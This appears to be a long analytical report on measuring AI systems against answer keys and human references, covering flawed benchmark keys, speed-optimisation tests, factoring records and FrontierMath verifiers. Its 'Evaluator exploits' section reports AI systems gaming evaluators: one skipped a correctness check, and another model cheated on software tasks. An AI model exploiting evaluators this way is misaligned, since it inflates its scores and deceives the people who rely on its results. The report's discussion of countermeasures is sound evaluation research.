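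The CritPt result is harder to interpret. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6 per cent on the 56 reviewed problems before anyone had repaired them, about 50 points above its published score. The choice of problems can explain little of this gap, because even if all the right answers in the published result had been among those 56, the score on them would have been only 40 per cent. The rest must come from differences in the evaluation. The reviewers used a different grader and wrote their own key, since the official solutions are not public, so they could not tell how much of the gap came from wrong official answers. Anthropic separately had experts correct 31 CritPt problem statements, and its Fable 5.1 model then scored 88.4 per cent. The two teams used different models and graders, but both found that strong models solve most of these problems.

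The reviewers' judgements are also uncertain. For the four benchmarks in the table, physics doctoral students saw an AI-written preliminary review of each case, which may have influenced them. Two students reviewed 196 of the 250 failures and gave the same label to 71 per cent of these, and a third reviewer settled the disagreements. In 34 of the 56 disagreements, one reviewer blamed the grader and the other blamed the benchmark. The other 22 concerned whether the model was at fault. Even if it was at fault in all 22, at least 216 of the 250 failures would have other causes.

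The corrected tests do reveal some real weaknesses. In one HLE question, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found three quantities, 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals instead of the quantities themselves. It made the same mistake in all four attempts. Other errors came from overlooking a special case that the question allowed, or from applying a published result where it did not hold. High scores on such questions also do not show that a system can do research. The Yale-led team had AI agents work on several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents did not fully solve any.

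### Humanity's Last Exam in other subjects

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built HLE with nearly 1,000 contributors. Contributors first tried each question on several leading models. A question with a short written answer went forward only if every model failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right. Human reviewers then checked whether the questions followed the guidelines, but the organisers did not expect them to verify every solution in full.

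This procedure favours questions with wrong keys, because a model that answers one of them correctly appears to fail. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 stumped the models. If the key was wrong in 3 per cent of all the attempts and no model ever matched a wrong key, about 2,100 of the 13,000 (16 per cent) would have had wrong keys. Later review could remove some of them, but only if reviewers worked through the solutions.

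Estimates of the error rate in Humanity's Last Exam depend on how people check it. The organisers had students solve samples of 200 questions and discussed each reported error with the question's author until they agreed. They estimated the final rate of expert disagreement at 15.4 per cent for the whole public set. For a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, the rate was about 18 per cent when several reviewers considered each case, and 25 per cent when a single objection was enough to count. FutureHouse, a research organisation that develops AI for science, judged about 29 per cent of the chemistry and biology answers wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

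The organisers argue that a lone reviewer will reject some good answers. In several cases, one reviewer knew of evidence, such as a decades-old paper, that confirmed an answer others had doubted. Some questions also rely on a contributor's own experiments, which outsiders cannot easily look up. These are good reasons to prefer several reviewers, but even by the organisers' lowest figure, nearly one question in six is in dispute.

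In a broader check, *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. For the corrections, two expert teams independently proposed repairs and a third group decided between them. These counts include questions on which only the worked solution was faulty, which does not affect scores. Seven leading models scored roughly 8 to 11 points higher on the revised set. On the questions whose text or answer had changed, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14 to 52 per cent.

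The team works at Alibaba, whose Qwen3-Max-Thinking was among the models tested, but that model gained no more than its rivals. As with the formula for independent errors, the faulty key lowered every model's score a good deal but hardly changed the overall ranking. Two models that had tied ended up 0.6 points apart after the corrections. On the corrected questions alone, however, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

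Among the questions that failed the first check, the reviewers judged about 37 per cent of the answers in mathematics and 38 per cent in biology and medicine to be wrong. They could not decide about most of those in engineering and the humanities, partly because they attempted repairs only in subjects where they thought experts could reliably settle the answer. They were also unsure about most of the physics answers in this group. The Yale-led reviewers, who worked on questions in their own areas of physics, reached a verdict on every failure they examined.

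### Tests that reject working code

Programming benchmarks usually run a program instead of comparing its text with an expert's, but the tests can still act as an answer key. In SWE-bench Verified, a system receives a real bug report and must repair the code so that it passes hidden tests. The developers who made the original repair also wrote those tests, sometimes to check details of their own solution.

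OpenAI released the benchmark SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 after three experts had reviewed each candidate task. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate that 5 to 10 per cent of the tasks contained errors, and now labels the benchmark as flawed. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which describes a new audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them.

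In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. One test loads a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a working repair that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. In one such task, the original repair fixed three faults and came with tests for all three, but the description covered only one.

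The flawed tasks make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, or 16 per cent. If no system could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84 per cent, and the best published score was already 80.9. But some systems could pass them because they had seen the original repairs during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the task description omitted, and the software version that had probably introduced it. Strict tests lowered scores and memorised answers raised them, so the published score could be too low or too high.

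OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Five engineers then reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34 per cent of the benchmark. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, put the figure at 27 per cent. The best models had already passed 80.3 per cent of all tasks, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. This is possible partly because some tests are too lenient. In 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, the fault the engineers named most often was that an incomplete repair could pass.

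Passing the tests also does not show that a repair is good enough to use. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked maintainers of three of the software projects in SWE-bench Verified to review repairs by people and AI systems. The maintainers would have rejected many AI repairs that passed the tests. But their verdicts are not a perfect answer key either, since they accepted only 68 per cent of the original human repairs, all of which the projects had once adopted.

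### Repairing a key by re-examining disagreements

Experts usually repair a key by rechecking only the questions on which strong systems disagree with it, which saves a lot of work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning in language models, rechecked the multiple-choice questions that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong answers in the key of a high-school exam. The other low-scoring questions were hard, depended on a picture or referred to another question.

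A model's confidence can help experts decide which questions to check first. Zhai and colleagues recorded each model's stated confidence in its answers. On the questions they later corrected, the models had often seemed badly overconfident, and the gap between confidence and score shrank once the key was right. Models can also give wrong answers with high confidence, so confident disagreement with the key is only a reason to check it.

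Researchers have been correcting answer keys in this way for years. The 2021 study of label errors covered the photographs in ImageNet, and later researchers re-annotated questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Almost anyone could settle a dispute over a photograph's label by looking at it, or a dispute over many of the questions in the language tests behind early claims of superhuman reading. Settling disputes over MMLU's harder questions takes someone who knows the subject, and HLE or CritPt may need one of a few specialists.

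Even then, checking an answer can take less skill than finding it. A physicist who might never have solved the question about the four stars can still see that the key's negative ratio is impossible. Another case involved a UGPhysics question about whether a spring that meets less resistance can return to its resting position sooner than one with just enough resistance to stop it overshooting. The key's answer was no, but the reviewer recognised that the model's answer of yes was right, because a spring that overshoots can reach the resting position earlier and then swing past it.

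Experts should form their own view before seeing the system's answer, or they may accept a plausible mistake. The engineers who reviewed SWE-Bench Pro did so before reading the AI analysis. For CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, the organisers asked specialists to outline an approach before reading the reference solution. Reviewers also need to check a random sample of questions where the system and the key agree, since both may be wrong. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every public ranking come with its audit results, the hidden requirements of its tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner set of questions. Readers could then see how much of a gain came from changes to the test.

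Repairing an answer key stops working when nobody can judge the system's argument. Experts already fail to resolve some cases, such as the 689 unsettled HLE questions, although many of these may lack a clear answer or need a different specialist. A harder case would be a right answer whose reasoning no available expert can follow. If the experts keep the old key, the system loses a point for a right answer. If they adopt the system's answer because the system is usually right, the key will partly consist of the system's own answers, and its next score will partly measure how consistent it is with them.

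## Programs scored by speed, size or cost

When a system's answer is a program, evaluators can measure its speed, its memory use or the number of bytes it sends without understanding how it works. Any of these measurements can be the score, provided the evaluators also confirm that the program works correctly.

*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts 32 tasks from supercomputing competitions to test AI agents. Each agent is a model combined with software that lets it edit files and run commands. The agent receives a working scientific program and has eight hours to make it faster. One program simulates airflow around a wing.

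The evaluator checks that the agent's version is correct before giving it any credit for speed. The wing program must complete all 250 rounds of its calculation and save five full snapshots of the airflow, and the evaluator compares the results with reference solutions. These solutions work like an answer key for what the program computes, but the agent can choose how to compute it and does not lose points if its program differs from an expert's.

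The evaluator then times the program, typically on four inputs. In most tasks, these include held-out cases, such as other airspeeds and wing angles. The held-out cases are often larger than the ones the agent practised on, so a change that helps only on small inputs raises the score less.

If the original program takes time B and the agent's version takes time T, a correct version scores 1 − T/B, the share of the running time it saves. A version that is incorrect or no faster scores 0. Halving the running time gives a score of 0.5, and cutting it to a tenth gives 0.9.

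Running times vary by chance, so Liu and colleagues also submitted the 32 original programs to the evaluator unchanged. Each should have shown a speedup of exactly 1, but the measured speedups ranged from 0.92 to 1.02. A gain of a few per cent on a single task may therefore be noise.

The 16 agents produced correct programs in 472 of 512 attempts, so they differed mainly in how much time their programs saved. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest average score, 67.4 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.4 per cent, or 65.6 per cent excluding three tasks on which its provider's safety system stopped it. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came third with 49.2 per cent.

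The order of the top two depends on how the results are averaged. By the geometric mean, which multiplies the speed-ups together and takes the 32nd root, Opus made programs 3.94 times as fast and Sonnet 3.83 times. The geometric mean gives more weight to very large gains, while the average percentage of time saved favours steady ones. Suppose one agent halves the running time on each of two tasks, while another cuts it to a tenth on one task and leaves the other unchanged. The first agent saves more time on average (50 per cent against 45 per cent), but the second has the higher geometric mean speed-up (3.2 against 2).

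Neither average shows whether an agent's programs are superhuman. The original programs are starting points, not the best that a human expert could do.

### Published code as the human reference

Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierCS 2*, compared agents' code with code that researchers had released alongside their papers. The test has 48 tasks in 13 areas of computer science, including databases, robotics and cryptography. For 47 tasks, Mang and colleagues took the software behind a paper and deleted the part that implements the paper's main contribution. The agent gets the rest and has to write a replacement that beats the researchers' deleted code. The remaining task is a code-breaking challenge with 200 public puzzles, where any solution that meets the published conditions counts.

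One task comes from SVG-EAR, a method for generating video with less computation. Video models spend most of their time on attention, a calculation that relates the parts of a video to one another. SVG-EAR chooses some parts of this calculation to do exactly and estimates the rest. Mang and colleagues deleted the routines that make this choice and produce the estimates. The remaining software still calls these routines, so the agent can see where its own code has to fit. To pass, the agent's version must run in at most 96% of the original's time and keep three measures of image quality within narrow margins of the original's.

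The agent has five hours. Depending on the task, it can submit between 3 and 100 versions for scoring on a set of development cases. After each submission, it sees its score and how many cases met each requirement. It never sees the original code, the evaluator or the held-out cases. At the end it chooses one version, and only that version's results on the final cases count. A run passes if this version meets the threshold on every metric and every held-out workload.

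Twelve agents each attempted all 48 tasks once. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 (58 per cent), and every other agent passed fewer than half. On 16 of the tasks, every agent failed. Mang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that puts agents and tasks on one scale. Under this model, the strongest agent has about an even chance of passing a task of median difficulty, so the test can still separate stronger systems from today's.

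The pass rule is strict because a run must meet every requirement. An agent with a 95 per cent chance of meeting each of 20 independent requirements would meet all of them only 36 per cent of the time. On the video task, most runs were faster than the original on every clip, but none passed. GPT-6 Astra's version was faster on every clip and, on average, closer to the result of the full calculation, but it failed because its image quality was too low on two clips. Across the whole test, most runs that scored higher overall than the original missed at least one requirement. A failed run may therefore have produced a program that many users would prefer to the human one.

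The original code was public, so some agents may have seen it during training. The test blocks internet access, so agents can't download the code, but they may still remember it. On the video task, a copy reproduced from memory would fail because it would be no faster than the original. But an agent that remembers the original could start from it and spend all five hours improving it.

### How a pass mark restores a ceiling

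A pass mark has much the same problem as an answer key, because a program that barely beats the human reference gets the same full marks as one that is a hundred times as fast. The table compares three ways of scoring a program when the human reference takes 100 seconds and the pass mark is 96 seconds.

| Running time | Pass mark | Share of time saved | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 s | fail | 0 | 1 |
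| 95 s | pass | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 50 s | pass | 0.50 | 2 |
| 10 s | pass | 0.90 | 10 |
| 1 s | pass | 0.99 | 100 |

The pass mark does not distinguish between programs that finish in under 96 seconds. The share of time saved keeps rising as programs get faster, but it is already 0.9 at ten times the speed and cannot exceed 1, so going from 10 seconds to 1 adds only 0.09. The speed-up is limited only by how fast the task can be done.

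In one FrontierCS 2 task, an agent has to improve QuarterPIR, a method for private lookups. A private lookup reads one entry in a database without letting the server that holds it learn which one. In QuarterPIR, the user's computer first builds a compact summary of the database, and each lookup then takes one short request and one short reply. The agent passes if every lookup returns the right entry and its version sends fewer bytes, is faster on every timing and needs less memory on the user's computer than the original.

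In the original code, each reply contains the answer and a check value for every group of entries in the database. The user's computer needs only one of these check values to correct its summary after the previous lookup. Asking for that value alone would reveal where the previous lookup went, so the server sends all of them.

The model Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced the whole list with two checksums, which are numbers calculated from all the check values. The user's computer has its own version of the values, which can differ from the server's in only two groups, and it can identify those groups. Two checksums are therefore enough to recover the value it needs, much as two equations are enough to find two unknowns. Some disk arrays use the same method to rebuild the contents of two failed disks.

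Most agents passed this task and got the same credit, but no other passing version shortened the lookup by nearly as much. GPT-6.1 Sol had a slightly higher overall score despite a far smaller saving. Mang and colleagues discovered the checksums only because they read the agents' code.

The overall score, which runs from 0 to 100, has no hard pass mark but can still have a ceiling. In one task, an agent has to compress the working memory that a language model builds up while reading an article. The score for each article is the share of questions the model then answers correctly, multiplied by 0.75 + 0.25e. Here e is 0.5 + (log₁₀ r)/6, where r is the speed of the agent's method relative to the human reference. The value of e is kept between 0 and 1, with a deduction if the compressed memory is larger than the reference's.

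A method's score is multiplied by 0.875 if it is as fast as the reference, by 0.917 if it is ten times as fast, and by the maximum of 1 if it is 1,000 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up therefore adds about four points out of 100 for an agent that preserves every correct answer. If the faster method loses 5 per cent of the correct answers, its score falls to 87.1, below the 87.5 of a method that runs at the reference speed and preserves them all. Speed can be measured exactly, but people still decide how much weight to give it relative to correct answers.

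An objective can also leave out a property that matters. In another task, agents designed a circuit that selects which waiting packet a network switch should send next. Three agents passed. Claude Opus 5.5 moved all the circuit's counters from memory into registers, which are faster but take up more of the chip. Its circuit was the fastest at the largest size tested and got the highest score, but it used the most logic blocks of the three. Gemini 4 Argon made the circuit faster while keeping it roughly as small as the original. The score doesn't account for chip area, so it can't show which design a manufacturer with limited chip space should choose. Mang and colleagues recommend publishing measurements of such unscored properties next to the pass rate.

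### Contests to train a language model faster

Human records can be a much more demanding reference than a single paper's code. In the NanoGPT speedrun, competitors train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as they can on eight Nvidia H100 processors. Each record becomes the reference for the next attempt, and nearly 100 records reduced the time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 39.9 seconds (Brunborg, 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling*).

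Evaluators also need to rerun the human reference instead of relying on its published time, because changes in timing methods and software can alter the result. Under a new timing method, one record program took 179.8 seconds instead of 176. Later, a newer version of PyTorch, the software library behind these programs, reduced the time from 178 to 173.8 seconds. Many records set through better training methods improved the time by less than that. A system could therefore appear to beat an old record just by running on newer software.

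AI agents have made rapid progress in this contest. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* gave models the program behind one record and asked them to reproduce the improvement that led to the next one. The leading models of 2025 struggled even with detailed hints.

By August 2026, agents could find substantial improvements on their own but still trailed the best humans. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs by 18 models in a version of the contest focused on the optimizer, the part of the training method that adjusts the model as it learns. Anthropic's Fable 5 had the best result, closing 81.7 per cent of the gap between the starting program and the human record. Opus 5 closed 53.6 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 35.9 per cent.

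How far an agent trails the human record depends on how long it works. On the contest's scale, where lower is better, the starting score was about 3,290 and the human record about 2,600, both inferred from the published percentages. Fable 5 reached 3,010 after 24 hours, about 41 per cent of the way to the record, and 2,726 after 8.7 days, so a one-day test would have missed half of its improvement.

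METR uses a constrained version of the contest, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, to study how much AI could speed up AI research. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on it and four other tasks in September. In a later assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its strong result in the budget contest and information from Anthropic. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. A contest with one measurable goal covers only part of that work, since researchers also decide which goals are worth pursuing.

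A task can still have a lot of room for improvement after a long series of small gains. Most records after January 2025 cut the training time by less than 5 per cent. In October 2026, Brunborg reduced it from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds, a larger proportional cut than all the earlier records since January 2025 combined. An estimate of the headroom based on the pace of those earlier records would have been far too low. Brunborg's method uses the computer's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a table of the words that usually follow each short sequence in a large body of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

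### What beating a human reference shows

EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports that in late 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 outperformed expert solutions on 86 of 100 scientific programming tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol on 81, GLM-5.3 on 67 and Grok 4.7 on 61. Each agent started from a working program and had up to 12 hours to improve it, and hidden test cases determined the final score. Opus won by more than five points on 72 of its 86 winning tasks.

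Each system attempted each task once. If the tasks are treated as a random sample, chance alone would typically shift the difference between two such totals by about five tasks, so Opus's lead over GPT-6.1 Sol may mean little. Chance is unlikely to explain 86 wins over the experts, but it is unclear how good the expert solutions were. EconoTimes does not report who wrote them, how long the experts worked or whether they were trying to maximise the same score as the agents. Without these details, the result shows that agents can improve on expert-written scientific software, but not that they are better than the best experts at this kind of work.

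Experts who write research software usually need it to be correct, demonstrate an idea and remain readable to colleagues, and they may stop optimising once it is fast enough for the paper. An agent that spends 12 hours optimising for the exact measure the test uses can therefore win without knowing anything the experts did not. Mang and colleagues reduce this advantage by scoring agents on the kinds of workload the original authors chose for their papers, but they cannot remove it, because those authors were not competing for the last few per cent of performance.

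Some gains require no new code. Liu and colleagues found that changing only the build and run settings of one molecular simulation program could make it run at anywhere from 0.29 to 2.12 times its original speed. To measure the effect of such settings on the results, they recalculated every agent's score against original programs with improved settings. The scores fell by only 0.5 to 2.4 points, so most of the savings had other causes. The same check would be useful wherever a human reference may have run with poor settings.

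AlgoTune, an earlier test, scores numerical programs by their speed-up over routines from widely used libraries. The developers of those routines had to make them reliable for many kinds of input, while an agent can specialise in the kind that the test contains. A program that runs twice as fast as the library routine is useful to someone with exactly that problem, but it does not show that the agent is a better programmer than the library's developers.

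Stronger references come from people who were competing for the same score. ALE-Bench takes its tasks from programming contests where people look for the best solution they can find to problems with no known optimum. Mang and colleagues note that agents remain below the top human experts on these tasks. *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (2026) compares agents with specialist programs, including GA-EAX, which searches for short routes through a list of stops, and a solver derived from the champion's entry in a 2018 optimisation challenge. A system that beat these programs would have beaten the work of people who spent a long time on the same objective.

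Training other AI models allows a similar comparison. PostTrainBench scores an agent by how well a model performs after the agent has trained it further. On one model-training task in *Singularity-Bench* (2026), the best agents' scores did not differ significantly from that of an expert-built recipe. Claude Opus 5.5 started its main training run after 44 minutes in one task and timed the final phase of training to finish before the deadline. It also chose between designs using a quick measurement that tracked the final score. These methods, which human engineers also use, work best when there is a clear number to improve.

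The number of wins can also hide how large the gains are. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents tried to improve published machine-learning methods on 20 scientific benchmarks. The best agent, the older Claude Opus 4.6, improved results by 10.4 per cent on average. But three benchmarks, with gains of 64.4, 46.4 and 14.7 per cent, account for more than half of that average, and the mean gain on the other 17 was about 5 per cent. Useful test results show, for each task, whether the agent beat the reference and by how much.

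Agents can also try far more versions than a person would, which is a problem if the evaluator counts the best measurement. Suppose running times vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2 per cent, and a program passes if it appears at least 4 per cent faster than the reference. A program that is no faster has about a 2 per cent chance of passing on one measurement, but about a 90 per cent chance if the agent can measure it 100 times and keep the best result. In FrontierCS 2, the evaluator prevents this by measuring the final version again and ignoring the scores the agent saw while working.

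Repeated attempts can also overfit a program to the development cases, even without random variation. Held-out cases reveal this if they differ enough from the development cases.

An improvement that holds up when measured again on held-out cases is real, however many attempts it took, and human programmers also test many versions. But any claim about the result should state the number of attempts and their cost. Mang and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led at the smallest budgets per run, although its reported costs were lower bounds, and that Claude Opus 5.5 led at the largest. Publishing only the best of many runs has the same effect as a larger budget. Prime Intellect's ranking lists each model's best validated result, with an average of eight or nine runs per model, whereas FrontierCS 2 reports results from one run per task.

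A single run can also understate an agent's ability. When Liu and colleagues reran two of their agents on all 32 tasks, the average score had a standard deviation across runs of 2.5 points for one agent and 4.4 for the other. Part of this variation arises because the effect of one change can depend on another. One change to a program that simulates quantum computers made it 1.01 times as fast by itself, but 6.4 times as fast once another change was in place. An agent that tries the first change alone may discard it and miss the larger gain.

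### Evaluator exploits

In a speed test, a program can exploit a flaw in the evaluator by skipping part of the computation, returning answers prepared in advance or interfering with the measurement. Its score can then rise far above the human reference, and may look exactly like a superhuman result, even though the program has not improved.

In February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer had made programs for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, up to 100 times as fast. Other programmers could not reproduce some of the gains, and the company acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in the evaluator that let it avoid the correctness check.

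By 2026, exploits were frequent enough to make some test results hard to interpret. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model from the physics audit, on a set of software tasks and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The model's measured ability depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. Suppose a system does 50 of 100 tasks properly, passes 20 through exploits and fails 30. Its score is 70 per cent if exploits count as successes, 50 per cent if they count as failures, and 62.5 per cent (50 of 80) if testers drop the 20 exploited tasks.

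Counting exploits as failures is the safest choice for a claim of superhuman performance, because it credits only work the system has done. It may understate ability, since the system might have been able to do some of those tasks properly. It also covers only the exploits that testers noticed. A rate from one set of software tasks may not apply to speed contests, where both the checks and the incentive to get around them are different.

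Separating the agent from the evaluator prevents many exploits. In FrontierCS 2, the two run in isolated environments, and the agent can only submit changes to permitted files and receive a score and a short message. On tasks that need GPUs, the agent can experiment on one GPU, but the evaluator runs the scored measurement on another. The agent therefore cannot directly access the clock, the checking code or the original solution.

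In Accelerate Bench, the evaluator rebuilds the program from the submitted files after the agent has finished, so changes the agent made elsewhere on its machine don't affect the score. Held-out cases help protect against answers prepared in advance. The evaluator also times and checks the whole job. For example, one task requires a text-generating program to save its progress and resume in a new process, so an agent that speeds up the program by leaving out the save will fail.

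Liu and colleagues tested their checks on two of the 32 tasks by submitting 14 programs prepared for the test. All six valid programs passed, and all eight faulty ones failed. Four of the faulty programs had passed tests of the component they changed, and only the checks on the complete application caught them. This is good evidence that the checks catch the faults their designers had in mind, but weaker evidence that they would catch other faults found by an agent with eight hours to look for them.

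Some requirements cannot be confirmed by running the program. Correct results from any number of private lookups do not prove that the server learned nothing about them. Mang and colleagues solved this with a task rule that the server may see only information derived from the request that the original program would have sent, so an agent cannot save bytes by giving up privacy.

Implausible results are worth checking, because a program that seems to run faster than its hardware physically allows must have exploited a flaw. But an exploit can also produce a believable gain of 20 per cent. Reading the winning programs can catch exploits that the automatic checks miss, just as it revealed the two checksums. The reader has to be able to follow the program, though, and as agents' programs become harder to understand, what human reviewers can understand will again limit which results testers can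 trust.

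## Unsolved problems whose answers can be checked

For some unsolved problems, anyone can check whether a proposed answer is right. These problems have no answer key or human reference, because both come from people who have already done the task. A correct answer is therefore one that no person had found before.

Factoring is the simplest case. Starting in 1991, the security company RSA published large numbers, each the product of two secret primes, and challenged people to find the primes. A widely used form of encryption relies on this task being hard. Hall explains in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that confirming a proposed factor takes a single division.

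On 19 September 2026, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored the 270-digit number RSA-896 with help from the company's model Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the number and its two 135-digit factors. The factors end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 = 449,391, so their product must end in 391, as RSA-896 does. Some wrong pairs would also pass this test, but none would pass the full multiplication, which takes a computer a tiny fraction of a second.

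### The factoring records and the AI's share in them

RSA-896 is 896 binary digits, or bits, long. Sixteen days earlier Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, had factored the 862-bit RSA-260. The previous record dated from 2020. The computing times below come from *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), from kjfriedo, in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, and from Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*

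| Number | Size | Factored | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 bits | 2020 | about 2,700 core-years on ordinary processors |
| RSA-260 | 862 bits | 3 September 2026 | about 13 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 896 bits | 19 September 2026 | about 30 GPU-years |

All three computations used the number field sieve, which searches for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the number being factored. For 91, the squares 10² = 100 and 3² = 9 both leave 9, so 91 divides 10² − 3² = (10 − 3)(10 + 3) = 7 × 13. For RSA-260, finding a suitable pair of squares meant collecting 8.3 billion different relations between smaller numbers and then solving a system of equations with about 656 million rows.

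The AI agents helped to improve existing factoring software rather than inventing a new method. According to kjfriedo, Lu's technical account credits Cognition's agent, Devin, with helping to write and speed up the GPU code, tune the settings and organise the computation. The software was a heavily optimised version of CADO-NFS, the open-source program behind the 2020 record. Lu estimates that the most expensive stage now costs about a tenth of what it did with the best publicly known methods. Eisele describes similar work by Weis, who used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to GPUs.

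The factors show none of this. The day after Lu posted the first one, Hall reported that Lu had apparently used no AI, although Devin's own account on X conflicted with this. Lu's technical description followed five days later. Anyone could have checked the factor on the first day, but that would not have shown which report was right. Measuring the agents' contribution would require knowing how long the same engineers would have needed with the same GPUs but without the agents.

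The previous record had also stood for six years partly because few people had tried seriously to break it. Thomé, a member of the team that factored RSA-250, told Hall that factoring RSA-260 was certainly feasible and that he expected it to take about three times as much computation. Lu's computation would have cost about $414,000 at normal prices. A well-funded team without AI could probably have set the record earlier.

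A much larger jump would be stronger evidence of new ideas. Banks and websites commonly use 2,048-bit numbers, and *Is RSA broken?* estimates that factoring one with the number field sieve would be about 35 billion times as hard as factoring RSA-896. If a system factored RSA-2048 on conventional computers, the factors alone would therefore show that it almost certainly had a better method.

### Research problems that a program can grade

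Epoch AI applies the same idea to research mathematics in a benchmark called FrontierMath: Open Problems, which had 50 problems at the end of July 2026. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board of three mathematicians judges how much a solution would matter. Even the lowest of the four tiers, "Moderately Interesting", includes only problems that were posed at least ten years ago and that at least two independent teams have worked on. A solution in the highest tier would be a candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics.

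The solution to each problem is a mathematical object or an algorithm that a specially written program, called a verifier, can check. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a grid of 668 rows and 668 columns, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of the columns. There are 2 to the power of 446,224 ways to fill a grid of this size, far too many to search, but a program can check any one of them by comparing 222,778 pairs of rows.

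Some verifiers accept strong evidence instead of a full proof. For example, mathematicians believe that factoring certain large numbers within a given time would require a general breakthrough. A program that factors them in that time passes, even though a few fast factorisations do not prove that it would always succeed.

Writing a reliable verifier is difficult. Epoch AI tests each verifier on variants of the problem with known solutions, but in July it still removed two problems because their verifiers were not good enough at recognising correct solutions. It later removed a third because it had lost confidence that there was a counterexample small enough for the verifier to check. If a verifier rejects a correct solution, the system gets no credit, just as it would with a wrong answer key. A false rejection is also harder to notice on an unsolved problem, because people expect most attempts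 to fail.

OpenAI is the only organisation to have bought access to the verifiers, so it can try many more answers than its rivals. Comparing companies by the number of problems solved would therefore be unfair, although each solution is still valid if the verifier is sound, because a matrix either meets the conditions or does not. The extra attempts would also give a system more chances to find an exploit if a verifier had a flaw.

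### Which problems AI has solved

The first problem AI solved was a conjecture that the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that they had failed to settle it then and in several later attempts. Brian thought the result worth publishing in a specialist journal, but Epoch AI removed the problem in July 2026 because, in hindsight, it was not notable enough. It would also have failed the ten-year requirement, since it was only seven years old. Epoch AI had already removed another problem with an AI-generated solution in March because it decided that no solution to that problem would be publishable in its own right.

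Credit was harder to assign in two cases that followed in August. Epoch AI credited humans with solving the inverse Galois problem for the group M23, which asks for a polynomial whose roots have a particular set of about ten million symmetries. The team had worked with AI, and one member said it would probably be impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and the AI reasoning. Epoch AI at that time counted a problem as solved by AI only if the core ideas were unambiguously the AI's. A day later, it marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI after a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution by three people and Claude. That decision was provisional, in case the people turned out to have contributed significantly to the main ideas.

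In September Epoch AI introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems that an AI system did not solve by itself but that people probably would not have solved without it. It relabelled several problems and suggested counting them as AI solutions in analyses with only two categories. Relabelling can therefore change the number of problems counted as solved by AI even when no new problem has been solved. The verifier checks only whether a solution is correct, so people have to decide who deserves the credit, usually by relying on the solvers' own descriptions.

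### How Lean checks a proof

A verifier can confirm that an object has the required properties, but it usually cannot confirm that no such object exists. That takes a proof, and most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language for other experts to read. Evaluation then depends on human judges again, and a proof may be too long or too unfamiliar for any available expert to check with confidence.

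Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, calls it the most popular language of its kind among mathematicians. A person or AI system writes a theorem and its proof in code. Lean checks that each step follows, by fixed rules of logic, from the definitions, a few basic assumptions and results already proved, and rejects the proof if any step does not. It doesn't compare the proof with a model proof, so it accepts a valid proof even if the argument is unusual.

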